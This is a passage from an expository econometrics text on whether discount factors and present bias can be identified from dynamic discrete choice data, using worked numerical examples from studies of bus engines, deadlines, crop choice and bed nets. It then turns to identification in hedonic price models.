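The choice gap between states 1 and 2 is ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.49/0.51), or 0.040. The values of m are 0.69, 0.67 and 0.11, so state 3 is the worst state. Option 1 makes state 3 much more likely, especially from state 2, so choosing it lowers expected future value by different amounts in the two states.

Here D is (−0.65, 0.90, −0.25), and Dm, the difference in stakes if only the next period counted, is 0.129. It is nonzero, as Magnac and Thesmar's rank condition requires. Under their restriction, δ would be 0.040/0.129, or 0.31. Under the restriction on payoffs, the later terms of the series also count, and here they are negative. The right side of the equation is zero at δ = 0, rises to about 0.07 when δ is near three-quarters, and falls almost to zero as δ approaches 1, so it equals 0.040 at both δ = 0.34 and δ = 0.95.

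The difference in stakes is about 0.12 at δ = 0.34 and about 0.04 at δ = 0.95, and multiplying either by its discount factor gives the observed gap. Option 1's implied payoff in states 1 and 2 is about 0.08 if δ is 0.34 and about 0.28 if δ is 0.95. Even with more data of the same kind, we couldn't tell whether the agent hardly looks ahead and gets little from option 1, or is patient, gets over three times as much from it, and knows what it does to her prospects.

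If the agent picked option 1 in state 2 with probability 0.48 instead of 0.49, the gap would be 0.080. That is above the highest point of the curve, so no discount factor would fit, whereas two fit at 0.49. We can therefore use data to reject the restricted model, while the unrestricted model fits any choices. But sampling error in an ordinary survey is often larger than the one percentage point between these two cases.

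### Why the solutions are isolated

The equation can have several solutions, but they can't fill an interval. Moving everything to one side gives a power series in δ that converges for δ between −1 and 1. This function is real analytic, so its zeros are isolated unless it is zero everywhere. It isn't zero everywhere if either the choice gap or Dm is nonzero. The right side is zero at δ = 0, so if the gap is nonzero, the two sides differ there. If the gap is zero but Dm isn't, the right side moves away from zero as soon as δ does. Each solution is therefore locally identified.

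Abbring and Daljord could not rule out infinitely many solutions approaching δ = 1. Abbring and colleagues later ruled this out by multiplying the equation by a determinant. This turns it into a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of states, so with three states, at most three discount factors can solve it.

The theorem covers every data set that meets a stated condition, not just generic ones, and a researcher can check whether hers does. A two-state case that Abbring and Daljord mention shows why the check matters. If there are only two states and option 1 pays the same in both, the states don't differ in anything the agent cares about, so she behaves the same way in both. The choice gap is zero, Dm is zero, and every δ fits. Almost all conceivable data have a nonzero gap and so meet the theorem's condition, but the model can't produce any of them. Fang and Wang missed this problem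 in their own result, but here a researcher with data from the model would see the condition fail.

Some problems have only one solution for δ. In Rust's study of bus engines, Harold Zurcher, the manager of a bus fleet, decides each month whether to keep running a bus or replace its engine. Replacement is the reference option and resets the mileage to zero. Whatever Zurcher does this month, replacing the engine next month leads to the same mileage, so the effects of this month's choice disappear. Economists call this one-period finite dependence. All terms of the series after the first cancel, so δ equals the choice gap divided by Dm. If the effects take ρ periods of the reference option to disappear, the equation is a polynomial in δ of degree ρ and has at most ρ solutions.

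But finite dependence doesn't imply the exclusion restriction. In Zurcher's case, the restriction requires two mileages at which running the bus costs the same, and Abbring and Daljord concede that this assumption is questionable.

The paper also describes a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market where conditions change for reasons outside its control. One-period dependence holds, and δ is generally identified if entering the market is costly. If entry is free, the firm can ignore the future and take whatever profit is available today, so δ cannot be recovered from its choices. Free entry is a narrow exception because it is a single point among the possible entry costs, but someone might well want to consider it, just as they might want to consider the case where rain has no effect on supply.

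Finite dependence is sufficient but not necessary. If the right side of the equation rises steadily with δ, it can equal the observed gap at most at one value of δ. This is the case in a stylised model in which women gain experience by working and may lose it by staying at home. The true δ is 0.80, and no other value fits. The rank condition isn't necessary either. In another example, Dm is zero, but the later terms of the series still give a unique solution, δ = 0.90.

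### Several restrictions at once

A variable that affects only the future usually gives more than one pair of states with equal payoffs. Each pair gives an equation in δ, and the true δ solves all of them. In a four-state example by Abbring and Daljord, one equation has solutions 0.17 and 0.90 and another has 0.07 and 0.90, so together they identify δ = 0.90.

They conjecture that two such equations generically share only the true solution, but they call generic point identification "of limited practical value" here, partly because nobody can describe the exceptions in economic terms. They raised the same reservation in their comment on Fang and Wang.

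The other reason is sampling error. Abbring and Daljord changed the choice probabilities in the four-state example by too little to show at two decimals. One equation then had solutions 0.16 and 0.91, and the other had 0.25 and 0.68. The closest match is now between 0.16 and 0.25, far from the truth. They recommend estimating the identified set instead of a single point. In their illustration this gives two intervals, from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91, which are awkward to report but fairly represent the evidence in the sample.

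### Adding present bias

Present bias adds a second unknown, β, to the discount factor δ. For any β and δ, exactly one set of payoffs reproduces the choices of a sophisticated agent, so choices alone still cannot identify β and δ. Abbring and colleagues therefore start from two exclusion restrictions.

The only change to the derivation is in V, which now depends on what the agent's future selves will actually do. For a sophisticated agent, this is in the data. In the formula for V, βQ₀ + (1 − β)Q̄ replaces Q₀, where Q̄ contains the transition probabilities that result from her observed behaviour.

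Three periods are enough to see how this works. In period 2 the only future is period 3, which gets the weight βδ. An exclusion restriction in period 2 gives

choice gap in period 2 = βδD₂m₃,

where the subscripts are dates. If D₂m₃ isn't zero, this determines the product βδ. Further restrictions in period 2 would only determine the same product again. A restriction in period 1 gives

choice gap in period 1 = βδD₁(m₂ + βδ(Q₀ − Q̄)m₃ + δQ̄m₃).

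Since βδ is already known, the only unknown left is the δ in the last term. The data determine δ if D₁Q̄m₃ isn't zero, and dividing βδ by δ then gives β.

With longer horizons, the two equations are polynomials of higher degree. By Bézout's theorem, two polynomial equations of degrees p and q in two unknowns have at most pq solutions, unless the polynomials share a factor. A restriction in period t of a T-period problem has degree T − t in βδ and δ, so restrictions in periods s and t leave at most (T − s)(T − t) pairs (β, δ). With an infinite horizon and J states, the bound is J². There can be fewer solutions than the bound allows, as in the three-period case, which has one solution and a bound of two.

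A shared factor prevents identification because every point where it is zero solves both equations, and those points usually form a curve. For example, if both restrictions come from the next-to-last period, each equation fixes only βδ, so every pair of β and δ with the right product solves both. Apart from special cases like this one, Abbring and colleagues found no economic interpretation of shared factors. But a researcher can detect them with a determinant called the resultant, which is zero for every δ when the equations share a factor.

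They write that the discount factors are "usually identified". This is looser than generic identification in the parameter space, which would require proving that the parameter values leading to a shared factor have measure zero. They instead prove a bound that holds for any data in which the polynomials are nonzero and share no factor.

### A million agents along a curve

Abbring and colleagues then simulated a three-period problem with six states, β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50. Given the exact choice and transition probabilities, their method recovered both β and δ, so the parameters are identified. Next they drew 100 data sets of a million agents each and estimated β and δ from every one. The estimates are spread along the curve βδ = 0.40, so the product is estimated fairly precisely but β and δ separately are not.

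This happens because β and δ appear in the equations almost entirely as the product βδ. Only the term δQ̄m₃ separates them, and it moves closely with the other terms. The misfit that the estimator minimises has a long curved trough along βδ = 0.40, and is barely lower at the true values than elsewhere in the trough. A time-consistent agent with δ = 0.40 lies in the same trough, and fitting a model without present bias to the simulated data did give an estimate of 0.40.

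Identification guarantees that the trough has one lowest point, but not that a realistic sample is large enough to find it. A million agents were too few here, and most surveys have a few thousand. How much this matters depends on what the estimates are for. If a policy changes only what happens next period, knowing βδ may be enough. But Fang and Wang wanted to know how many women would have mammograms if they had no present bias, which requires knowing β itself.

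Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions capture present bias poorly, because its defining feature is preference reversal. In Thaler's example, people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in a year and a day than one in a year. Abbring and colleagues suggest basing identification on choices that reveal such reversals more directly, like paying to restrict one's future options.

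None of this covers partially naive agents, whose expectations about their own future behaviour are not in the data. According to Abbring and colleagues, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi showed in 2019 that partially naive preferences are point identified in a narrower setting, a three-period model of the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets, under particular exclusion restrictions. Nobody seems to have replaced the void proof for Fang and Wang's infinite-horizon model.

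### Using the calendar as the excluded variable

If payoffs don't change over time but the end of the problem is approaching, the date affects only the value of the future. Workers one year and ten years from retirement may find today's training equally tedious, but the training is worth more to the worker with ten years left. Tsubota (2021, published 2026) used this idea in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* to show that β and δ are point identified for sophisticated agents with a finite horizon.

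The result gives a formula for both parameters under conditions that a researcher can partly test. With J states, she needs J − 1 known equalities between payoffs and at least 3J − 1 periods of data (14 for five states), and a matrix built from the data must have full rank. Tsubota restricts the result to sophisticated agents because the degree of naivety would otherwise not be identified.

His simulations have the same weakness as those of Abbring and colleagues. With 10,000 agents, 16 periods, δ = 0.75 and β = 0.70, the estimates were right on average, but their standard deviations were 0.27 for δ and 0.29 for β. A number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 also has a standard deviation of 0.29. The estimates of the two payoff parameters had standard deviations of about 0.01 or less.

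*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) drops the assumption that the researcher knows what happens after the last observed date. The agents are time-consistent, such as a firm that decides each period whether to repair a machine. Comparing two dates at which the machine is in the same condition cancels the payoff and leaves δ times a change in the value of a machine in good condition. Since that change is unknown, any δ fits. A third date links this change to the next one, which makes it possible to eliminate the unknown. In the paper's example with two conditions, good and worn, δ = 0.1057/0.1321 = 0.80.

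Identifying δ takes more dates when the transitions between states are more complicated. In three designs with four states, it took three, four and five dates. With one date fewer in each design, every δ between 0 and 1 fitted the data. One more wave of a survey can therefore shrink the identified set from the whole interval to a point.

Precision improves much more slowly. In the hardest design, which had little information about discounting, the typical 95% confidence set for δ with 10,000 observed histories covered the entire range that Liu and Lin searched. With a million histories, its median length was still 0.74.

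With a million histories from present-biased agents (β = 0.70, δ = 0.80), a model that estimated β had a smaller average bias in δ than one that wrongly omitted present bias, 0.034 against 0.049. But its estimates varied so much more that their root mean squared error was larger, 0.109 against 0.083, so a researcher who only wanted to be close to the true δ would have done better with the model that omitted present bias.

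### The shape of payoffs and the distribution of shocks

Exact equality of payoffs is a strong assumption. Economic theory more often suggests the direction in which payoffs change, for instance that they rise with profitability, and Hao and colleagues show that such weaker restrictions are informative too. For each δ, the researcher can check whether any payoffs that reproduce the choices also satisfy the restriction, and discard that δ if none do. Inequalities like this one give bounds on δ. Equalities, such as payoffs that double when all their inputs double, give polynomial equations that can leave a few values of δ or just one. The method doesn't need the convention that one option pays zero.

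They applied it to farmers' choices of crops in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. In one group of fields, corn followed corn about 40% of the time. For these fields, the assumption that payoffs rise with market profitability put δ between 0.681 and 0.848. The interval is fairly wide, but it excludes the values between 0.9 and 0.99 that most studies assume. It also requires weaker assumptions than a point estimate would, since few people would dispute that farmers prefer more profitable crops.

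All the positive results so far assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the payoff shocks. Hao and colleagues allow distributions other than the extreme value one, but the researcher still has to specify which. In the three-state example, m is 0.11 in state 3 only because, under the extreme value distribution, a 90% chance of choosing option 0 implies that m is −ln 0.90. A different distribution would give a different m, and therefore different solutions for δ.

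Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, studied what can be identified without knowing the distribution of the shocks. In Rust's bus model, they found that the assumed distribution can considerably affect the estimates. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) revisits the same model. Even if payoffs are linear in mileage and the centre and spread of the shocks are fixed, there is a region of intercepts and slopes in which every point reproduces the choice probabilities exactly when paired with a suitable shock distribution.

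As Abbring and Daljord report the result, if the shocks can have any continuous distribution that satisfies the usual independence assumption, the identified set for δ is again the whole unit interval, even when the researcher knows the functional form of the payoffs.

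## Inferring impatience from when people finish a task

Many people pay a parking fine or file a tax return just before it is due. Present bias is one possible reason, and some economists have treated finishing near a deadline as a sign of it. But a patient person may also wait if today is busy and tomorrow might be quieter. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) proved that if the analyst doesn't know how the payoff from the task varies from day to day, completion dates contain no information about β or δ for either sophisticated or fully naive agents.

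In the model, an agent has T periods to do a task once. Each period she sees what finishing now would be worth to her (a negative number if the task is unpleasant) and then finishes or waits. The payoffs are independent draws from one distribution F, which she knows and the analyst does not. If she never finishes, she receives a known penalty in the period after the deadline. For every period t, the analyst observes the exact completion rate pₜ, which is the probability that the agent finishes in that period if she has not finished before.

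Assuming that F is the same in every period makes the analyst's job easier. If F could change daily, any preferences could explain any completion rates. For example, the cost of the task could be either zero or one, with the chance of a zero cost on each day equal to that day's completion rate.

### Two periods and a compulsory deadline

Suppose there are two periods, and an agent who waits in period 1 has to do the task in period 2. The payoff is 0 or 2 with equal chance, so it averages 1, and in period 1 she values waiting at βδ. Whether βδ is 1, 0.5 or any other value between 0 and 1, waiting is worth more than 0 and less than 2, so she finishes early if the payoff is 2 and waits if it is 0. Half of the agents therefore finish early whatever βδ is, and here even an analyst who knew F would learn nothing about impatience.

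Any early completion rate strictly between 0 and 1, not just one half, fits any βδ. If the payoff is 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, waiting is worth 2pβδ. This always lies between 0 and 2, so a share p of agents finish early whatever βδ is. The original example also works for an unpleasant task whose payoff is 0 or −2.

With a smoother distribution of payoffs, βδ does affect behaviour, but the analyst has to know the distribution to infer βδ. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 2, the share finishing early is 1 − βδ/2, and an analyst who sees half of the agents finish early concludes that βδ = 1. If payoffs instead follow an exponential distribution with the same mean, the share is exp(−βδ), which fits the same data equally well but implies that βδ = 0.69.

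### Fitting any discounting parameters

The general theorem for sophisticated agents applies to any list of completion rates with 0 < p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_T < 1. For every β and δ above 0 and up to 1, and for every penalty, some distribution F makes the agent finish at exactly those rates. Heidhues and Strack prove the same result for fully naive agents when δ is below 1 and the penalty is negative. The theorem for sophisticated agents extends to compulsory tasks, where the last completion rate is 1.

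A three-period example shows how a change in F can offset a change in β. Suppose δ = 1, the task is compulsory in period 3, and there are three possible payoffs, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The agent finishes when her payoff exceeds a cutoff equal to the value she places on waiting at that moment.

| Agent | Possible payoffs | Cutoff in period 1 | Cutoff in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
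| Time-consistent | 0, 4, 10 | 4.80 | 3.20 |
| β = 0.5, sophisticated | 0, 1.5, 10 | 1.84 | 1.23 |
| β = 0.5, naive | 0, 1.5, 10 | 1.98 | 1.23 |

All three agents finish in period 1 only if they draw the 10, and in period 2 if they draw either of the two higher payoffs. Their completion rates in periods 1, 2 and 3 are 20%, 50% and 100%. If the present-biased agents faced the first agent's payoffs, they would also accept the 4 in period 1, and their completion rate in that period would be 50%. Lowering their middle payoff from 4 to 1.5 makes their completion rates match the first agent's.

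The proof for sophisticated agents does this for any number of periods. Cutoffs fall as the deadline approaches, so the completion rates determine how much probability F has in each gap between neighbouring cutoffs: p₁ above the highest cutoff, p₂ − p₁ between the cutoffs of periods 2 and 1, and so on down to 1 − p_T at or below the lowest. They don't determine where in each gap the probability lies or how wide the gaps are. Heidhues and Strack put a lump of probability exactly on each cutoff, plus one lump above them all and one below. An agent whose payoff equals her cutoff waits. The condition that each cutoff equals the value of waiting then becomes a set of linear equations, which they solve one at a time from the lowest cutoff upwards. Putting the bottom lump low enough keeps the cutoffs in the right order.

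A naive agent is harder to fit because she expects her future selves to use different cutoffs from the ones they will use. The proof starts with a guess at the cutoffs and spreads the required probability evenly over each gap between them. It then works out which cutoffs an agent facing that distribution would choose. The guess works if it matches those cutoffs. For a fully naive agent, higher cutoffs lead to a distribution with better payoffs, and better payoffs raise her value of waiting, so Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a guess exists. For a partially naive agent, better payoffs can lower the perceived value of waiting, so the argument fails and the theorems don't cover her.

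### What completion rates can still reject

The model does make one testable prediction, which also holds for partially naive agents. Among people who have not yet finished, the share who finish on a given day never falls as the deadline approaches. This is because an agent becomes less choosy as she has fewer draws left. The share of *all* people who finish on a given day can still fall, because fewer of them are left, and Heidhues and Strack note that this happens in a study of tax filing by Martinez, Meier and Sprenger.

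This prediction is demanding, since five completion rates picked at random between 0 and 1 would be in rising order only once in 120 tries. Still, the range of the model has positive measure in the data space, whereas the range of Fang and Wang's model has measure zero whenever their rank condition holds. For sophisticated agents, almost every possible data set fits either every pair (β, δ) or none. Counting over parameters leads to the same conclusion, because if a parameter value produces completion rates strictly between 0 and 1, every other pair (β, δ) can produce the same rates with a suitable F. Abbring and Daljord invented a toy model to show that a model can be refutable yet identified nowhere, and the same is true here of a model that economists wanted to use.

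If completion rates did fall, we couldn't learn anything about time preferences from that either. Some other assumption would have to be wrong, perhaps the one that everyone is alike. Suppose some people always finish in the first of three periods and the rest always wait until the last. The completion rate then equals the first group's share of people in the first period, drops to zero in the second and rises to one in the third.

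### How much the assumed distribution matters

In practice, an analyst would choose a family of payoff distributions and estimate β. Heidhues and Strack give an example in which this produces wrong estimates even under ideal conditions. The agent is time-consistent, with β = δ = 1, and has five periods to finish. Her payoffs are uniform with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst knows the exact completion rates, the mean, the standard deviation and δ, and has to assume only the shape of the distribution. The analyst's best estimate of β is about 0.82 assuming normal payoffs, 0.76 if logistic, 0.63 if Laplace, and 0.56 or 0.57 if extreme value. The normal distribution fits so well that the analyst would have little reason to doubt it. Observing 30 or 60 periods doesn't eliminate the error. In a variant where the agent is naive with β = 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from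 the truth as the number of periods grows.

Even knowing the right family of cost distributions may not be enough to tell whether people are present-biased. In another example, drivers have 30 days to pay a parking fine. If time-consistent drivers and sophisticated drivers with β = 0.8 have slightly different log-normal costs of paying, their completion rates differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. Both rates are just above 73% on the last day, so a rush at the deadline is not evidence of present bias.

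Knowing the mean and variance of payoffs isn't enough if the penalty is unknown or the task is compulsory, because a time-consistent agent with δ = 1 can then produce any rising completion rates with any mean and any positive variance. Adding a constant to all her payoffs and the penalty, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change when she finishes. Evidence against time consistency would have to come from finer features of the distribution, such as symmetry, and it's hard to see how an analyst would know those.

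### Asking people what waiting is worth

One remedy is to collect more data while leaving F unknown. Suppose the analyst also learns what the agent would pay at the end of each period to be allowed to continue with the task. For tax returns, she could find out what people would pay to have someone else file for them immediately, with no effort on their part.

A single such value is not enough to infer impatience. In the two-period example, an agent who values waiting at 0.5 may have either βδ = 0.5 and payoffs of 0 or 2, or βδ = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1. How the value changes over time is more informative, because it should drop quickly as the draws run out if people wait in hope of a better draw, and more slowly if they wait because they dislike incurring costs now. For a sophisticated agent whose utility is linear in money, Heidhues and Strack derive from this a set of inequalities that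 any candidate pair (β, δ) must satisfy.

This inference requires a lot of data. In the example with uniform payoffs, five periods of exact completion rates and exact values leave every β from 0.82 to 1.28 possible, even if the analyst correctly assumes that δ = 1. With 20 periods and the same assumption, the inequalities restrict β to a narrow range. Without that assumption, β = 0.84 still fits the agent's behaviour, even though the agent is time-consistent.

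### Known shocks and an action that ends the problem

The other remedies assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the payoff shocks. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, study problems with a terminating action, such as installing solar panels or dropping out of school, that leaves nothing more to decide. They allow the average payoff of each action to depend on an observed state but not on the date.

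A researcher with data on the last three periods can work backwards. In the final period nobody has a future to weigh, so choices reveal the differences in payoffs between actions. One period earlier, the log odds of the choices shift by βδ times the expected value of reaching the final period. This is true for both sophisticated and naive agents, because the last decision involves no discounting for them to be mistaken about. Two periods before the end, a sophisticated agent takes into account that her next self will be present-biased, which introduces δ separately from βδ. The resulting equations, one for each observed state, are linear in βδ and δ, so an ordinary regression can estimate both. The equations have a unique solution if two matrices, both computable from the data, have full rank. The researcher doesn't need to set the payoff of any option to zero.

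The data don't show the choices a naive agent expects to make, but her current choices reflect them. Wang and colleagues use her behaviour two periods before the end to recover her expectations, which gives nonlinear equations in β and δ. Under a rank condition, they prove only local identification, so several isolated pairs of β and δ may fit. If the data stop before the final period, four consecutive periods locally identify a sophisticated agent's parameters, but Wang and colleagues have no result for naive agents in this case.

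Wang and colleagues call their results complementary to the negative theorem, which is fair because the two models differ in more than the assumption about shocks. But their formulas use the extreme value distribution, which did worst in the example above, where it made a time-consistent agent look strongly present-biased. Their argument would also work with other known distributions, but it is hard to know which one is right.

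### Menus and commitments

Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use changes in the available options, which, unlike payoffs, can be observed in the data. Suppose an agent faces the same choice in the same state after two histories that differ only in which options she will probably have next period. As with an exclusion restriction on payoffs, any difference in her behaviour then comes from her expectations about the future. For a time-consistent agent, this difference equals δ times a quantity that the researcher can compute.

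The method works only if menus depend on choices at least two periods back. If each menu depends only on the previous choice, the agent's previous choice affects only the menu she now faces, and her history does not otherwise affect her future.

Separating β from δ takes much more. Besides menus that depend on three past choices, Schiraldi and Levy require at least four options. One must bind the agent permanently from the next period on, and another must bind her permanently from some later date, like a savings contract signed today that starts in three months. They also assume that she is sophisticated. Few ordinary markets offer such a set. An experimenter could create one, but Schiraldi and Levy point out that the typical field experiment offers only one commitment in a single period, which is not enough.

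Looking for people who want to restrict themselves is not a very reliable test of time inconsistency. In this framework, someone who pays to remove her own future options must be time-inconsistent. But in Heidhues and Strack's model, even a sophisticated, strongly present-biased agent never wants an earlier deadline, because she would lose a chance of a better draw. A lack of demand for deadlines therefore doesn't show that people are time-consistent.

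### Beliefs about malaria

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, studied the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Odisha, India, where nearly half of the households they surveyed did not buy a net offered on credit. They asked respondents how likely malaria would be with and without a treated net, and what they expected to happen to their incomes. These beliefs serve as the excluded variable, as parents' longevity did for Fang and Wang.

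For sophisticated households, three periods identify β and δ, just as they do in Abbring and colleagues' three-period example. For time-consistent households, the last two periods are enough because β is 1. For naive and partially naive households, the general model gives only bounds, although Abbring and colleagues had said that a 2019 version point-identified partially naive preferences. A point estimate for naive households requires a further assumption, such as that they have the same δ as another type.

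The researchers did not observe each household's type, so they used survey answers about time preference as imperfect signals of it. They estimated that about a third of respondents were time-consistent, half naive and a sixth sophisticated. Their preferred estimates of β were 0.16 for sophisticated households and 0.06 for naive ones, far below Fang and Wang's 0.72. With δ close to one, a β of 0.06 means that avoiding a loss of 100 next period is worth about 6 today. To appeal to people who know they will procrastinate, the researchers also offered a contract that bundled the net with two later re-treatments. Naive households bought it more often than sophisticated ones, so taking up a commitment was a poor sign of sophistication.

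These estimates assume that the shock distribution and the payoff for one action are known, and that beliefs affect choices only through the expected future. The last assumption fails if fear of malaria makes life worse today, or if households that care more about the future have learned more about nets. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out both. They also measured beliefs only once and treated them as fixed, so a household that learned from experience whether its net worked would not fit the model.

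## The hedonic model: identified in general, but not in its most used form

A generic claim can have real content if it is about parameters or whole models. Fang and Wang's theorem was about almost all data and was empty, and the later results on time preferences mostly don't use generic claims. In *How common is identification in parametric models?*, McManus (1992) took up that question for nonlinear models. He established global identification for them and showed that assuming linear relationships, as researchers often do for convenience, can drastically limit what they can estimate. Lewbel credits him with the definition of generic identification in the parameter space.

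Geometry helps explain why nonlinear models are so often identified. As its parameter varies, a one-parameter model traces out a curve in the space of data, and identification fails where the curve meets itself. If the data are a single number, the curve lies on a line, and a model that doubles back, like the one with mean θ², still does so after any small change. If the data are two numbers, the curve lies in a plane and may cross itself, but typically only at isolated points, so almost every parameter value is identified. If the data are three numbers, a small change to the model removes the crossings. Whitney proved the general version in the 1930s. When a smooth model has n parameters in a closed, bounded region and the data contain at least 2n + 1 numbers, an arbitrarily small change to the model makes it identified everywhere, and sufficiently small further changes don't undo this.

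Counting over models gives a sensible result for the toy model in which the data are three readings of a₁ + a₂. That model passed Fang and Wang's test although it is identified nowhere. If each reading can instead be any weighted sum of a₁ and a₂, the readings determine both parameters for almost every choice of the six weights, but not when all the weights equal one. This is informative, but it doesn't help someone whose instrument reports a₁ + a₂. Economists have had much the same argument about hedonic models.

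### Paying people to put up with noise

A hedonic model treats a good or a job as a bundle of features and uses market prices to infer what people think of each feature. Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, gave the standard theory for competitive markets. Suppose that jobs differ only in how noisy they are, z, and that a job with noise z pays P(z). The marginal price P′(z) is the extra pay for one more unit of noise. Workers differ in their tolerance t, and one more unit of noise costs a worker Az − t in discomfort. She picks the job where the extra pay just covers the extra discomfort:

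P′(z) = Az − t.

Quiet machinery is expensive, so noise saves firms money. One more unit of noise is worth s − Bz to a firm, where z is the noise level and s varies across firms. Each firm chooses the z at which this value equals P′(z).

Rosen proposed estimating such a model in two steps. The researcher first estimates the pay schedule P(z) from market data and computes the marginal price at each worker's job. She then uses these marginal prices in the two conditions above to estimate workers' preferences and firms' technology.

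In Tinbergen's (1956) special case, discomfort and savings are quadratic in z, as here, and t and s are normally distributed, which makes the marginal price linear in z. For example, let A = 3 and B = 1, and let t have mean 0 and s mean 4, both with standard deviation 1. If P′(z) = 2 + z, a worker with tolerance t picks z = 1 + t/2 and a firm picks z = (s − 2)/2. The noise that workers accept and the noise that firms want are then both normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so the market clears.

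### Brown and Rosen's objection

James Brown and Harvey Rosen (a different Rosen) criticised the two-step method in 1982, and Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim (2004) set out to answer them in *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models*. The example illustrates the objection. Let tolerance be t = 0.6x + e, where the researcher observes x, such as age on a standardised scale, but not e, an independent normal term. In the second step she regresses the marginal price on z and x, hoping to find A = 3. But she computed the marginal price from the pay schedule as 2 + z, so the regression fits perfectly and only reproduces that formula, with an intercept of 2, a coefficient of 1 on z and a coefficient of 0 on x.

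The coefficient of 1 is a weighted average of the workers' A = 3 and the firms' −B = −1, with weights that depend on how much workers and firms each vary. The coefficient would equal A only if all workers were alike.

The data fit any A above 1, so a better regression wouldn't help. Suppose A were 5 and each worker's tolerance were 2 + 2t. Under the same pay schedule, each worker would choose the same job as before, so the market would still clear. But if the government paid every worker a bonus of 1 per unit of noise and the pay schedule stayed the same, workers would accept 1/(A − 1) more units of noise, which is 0.5 if A is 3 and 0.25 if A is 5.

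An economist would normally look for an excluded variable, like rainfall in the crop market. Features of the firm affect which noise levels are on offer and not how much a given worker minds noise, but they can't serve as excluded variables because tolerant workers sort into firms that gain a lot from noise. In the example, a worker with tolerance t always ends up at a firm with s = t + 4, so anything that predicts s also predicts the unobserved part of her tolerance. Many economists concluded that data from a single market could not identify preferences without arbitrary assumptions.

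### Why equilibrium prices bend

In the final draft of the reply, Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim (2003) trace the problem to the marginal price P′(z) being linear in z. If it is not linear, the marginal price carries information that z alone doesn't. Brown and Rosen knew this, but they and many later economists regarded such nonlinearity as an arbitrary assumption. Ekeland and colleagues' main theorem is that nonlinearity should be expected. In their model, the researcher doesn't know the shapes of marginal discomfort and marginal savings, how tolerance depends on observed traits, or the distributions of traits and unobserved tastes. For generic choices of these functions, the equilibrium marginal price is not a linear function of marginal discomfort or of marginal savings.

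Supply must equal demand at every noise level, which gives infinitely many equations, but a linear marginal price has only two unknowns, an intercept and a slope. Three noise levels are enough for the proof, because they give three equations in these two unknowns, and a transversality theorem then implies that generically there is no solution.

This kind of argument failed for Fang and Wang because they needed exactly one solution and the theorem gave them none. Here "no solution" is the desired conclusion, since it means that the equilibrium price schedule, which still exists, isn't straight. The theorem also ranges over the functions that describe workers and firms, so it concerns economies rather than conceivable data sets. These functions are the model's parameters, so a claim about almost all of them is also a claim about almost all models.

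Ekeland and colleagues define "generic" topologically, because spaces of functions have no natural counterpart of length or volume, so the term can't mean "outside a set of measure zero." A set is open if all points close enough to any member also belong to it, and dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every point of the space. A property is generic if it holds on the intersection of countably many open and dense sets. Marginal prices are generically nonlinear in this sense, so if an economy has a linear marginal price, there are economies arbitrarily close to it that don't.

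The theorem doesn't imply that an economy drawn at random would have a nonlinear price with probability one, although that would be true for many ways of drawing it. A topologically generic set can have zero length, even on the number line. For example, we can put a tiny interval around every fraction, with a total length below 0.1, then do the same with a total below 0.01, and so on. Each collection of intervals is open and dense, so the set of points that belong to every collection is generic, but it has zero length.

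Ekeland and colleagues also computed examples. They started from Tinbergen's case with A = B = 2, where the marginal price is exactly linear, and then drew a tenth of the workers and a tenth of the firms from a second normal distribution. This made the marginal price visibly curved. When they drew half of each side from the second distribution, it was far from linear.

They also argue that Tinbergen's case is implausible in itself, because tastes have to be exactly normal, some workers supply negative amounts of the feature, and marginal prices can be negative. How much this matters depends on the parameter values. In their own starting case, the marginal price averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so nearly everyone holds a job where more noise would mean less pay. In the example with P′(z) = 2 + z, by contrast, about 2% of jobs have negative noise and only about one in a billion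 has a negative marginal price, so most applied economists would not find the approximation absurd.

### How much information is in the bend

Suppose firms are slightly non-normal, in such a way that the marginal price becomes

P′(z) = 2 + z + κ(z − 1)²,

where κ is a small number. (The formula can't hold for extremely noisy or quiet jobs, but when κ is small hardly any jobs are affected.) Workers are as before, so P′(z) = 3z − 0.6x − e. Averaging over workers with the same x removes e:

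average P′(z) = 3 × (average z) − 0.6x.

If tolerance is linear in x, any x² term on the left must come from average noise, and its coefficient on the left is three times its coefficient in average noise. The researcher can estimate both coefficients and compute A as their ratio. Ekeland and colleagues' second estimation method works this way, with nonlinear functions of the workers' own traits as instruments, so it needs no variable from the other side of the market.

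When κ is small, the coefficient on x² is about 0.045κ in average noise and 0.135κ in the average marginal price. The ratio of the second to the first is 3 for any κ other than zero. At κ = 0 the ratio is zero over zero, as in the crop market when rain has no effect.

| κ | x² term in noise | x² term in marginal price | Workers needed for a standard error of 0.25 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.0135 | about 250,000 |
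| 0.01 | 0.00045 | 0.00135 | about 25 million |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The sample sizes assume that the researcher knows the pay schedule exactly. A bend of κ = 0.1 has a noticeable effect, raising the marginal price from 4 to 4.1 for a job two standard deviations noisier than average. But reducing the bend tenfold multiplies the required sample by a hundred. A method that also used the independence of x and e would need fewer workers, but that number would also grow a hundredfold for each tenfold reduction in κ. Econometricians call this the problem of weak instruments.

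### Which functional form is doing the work

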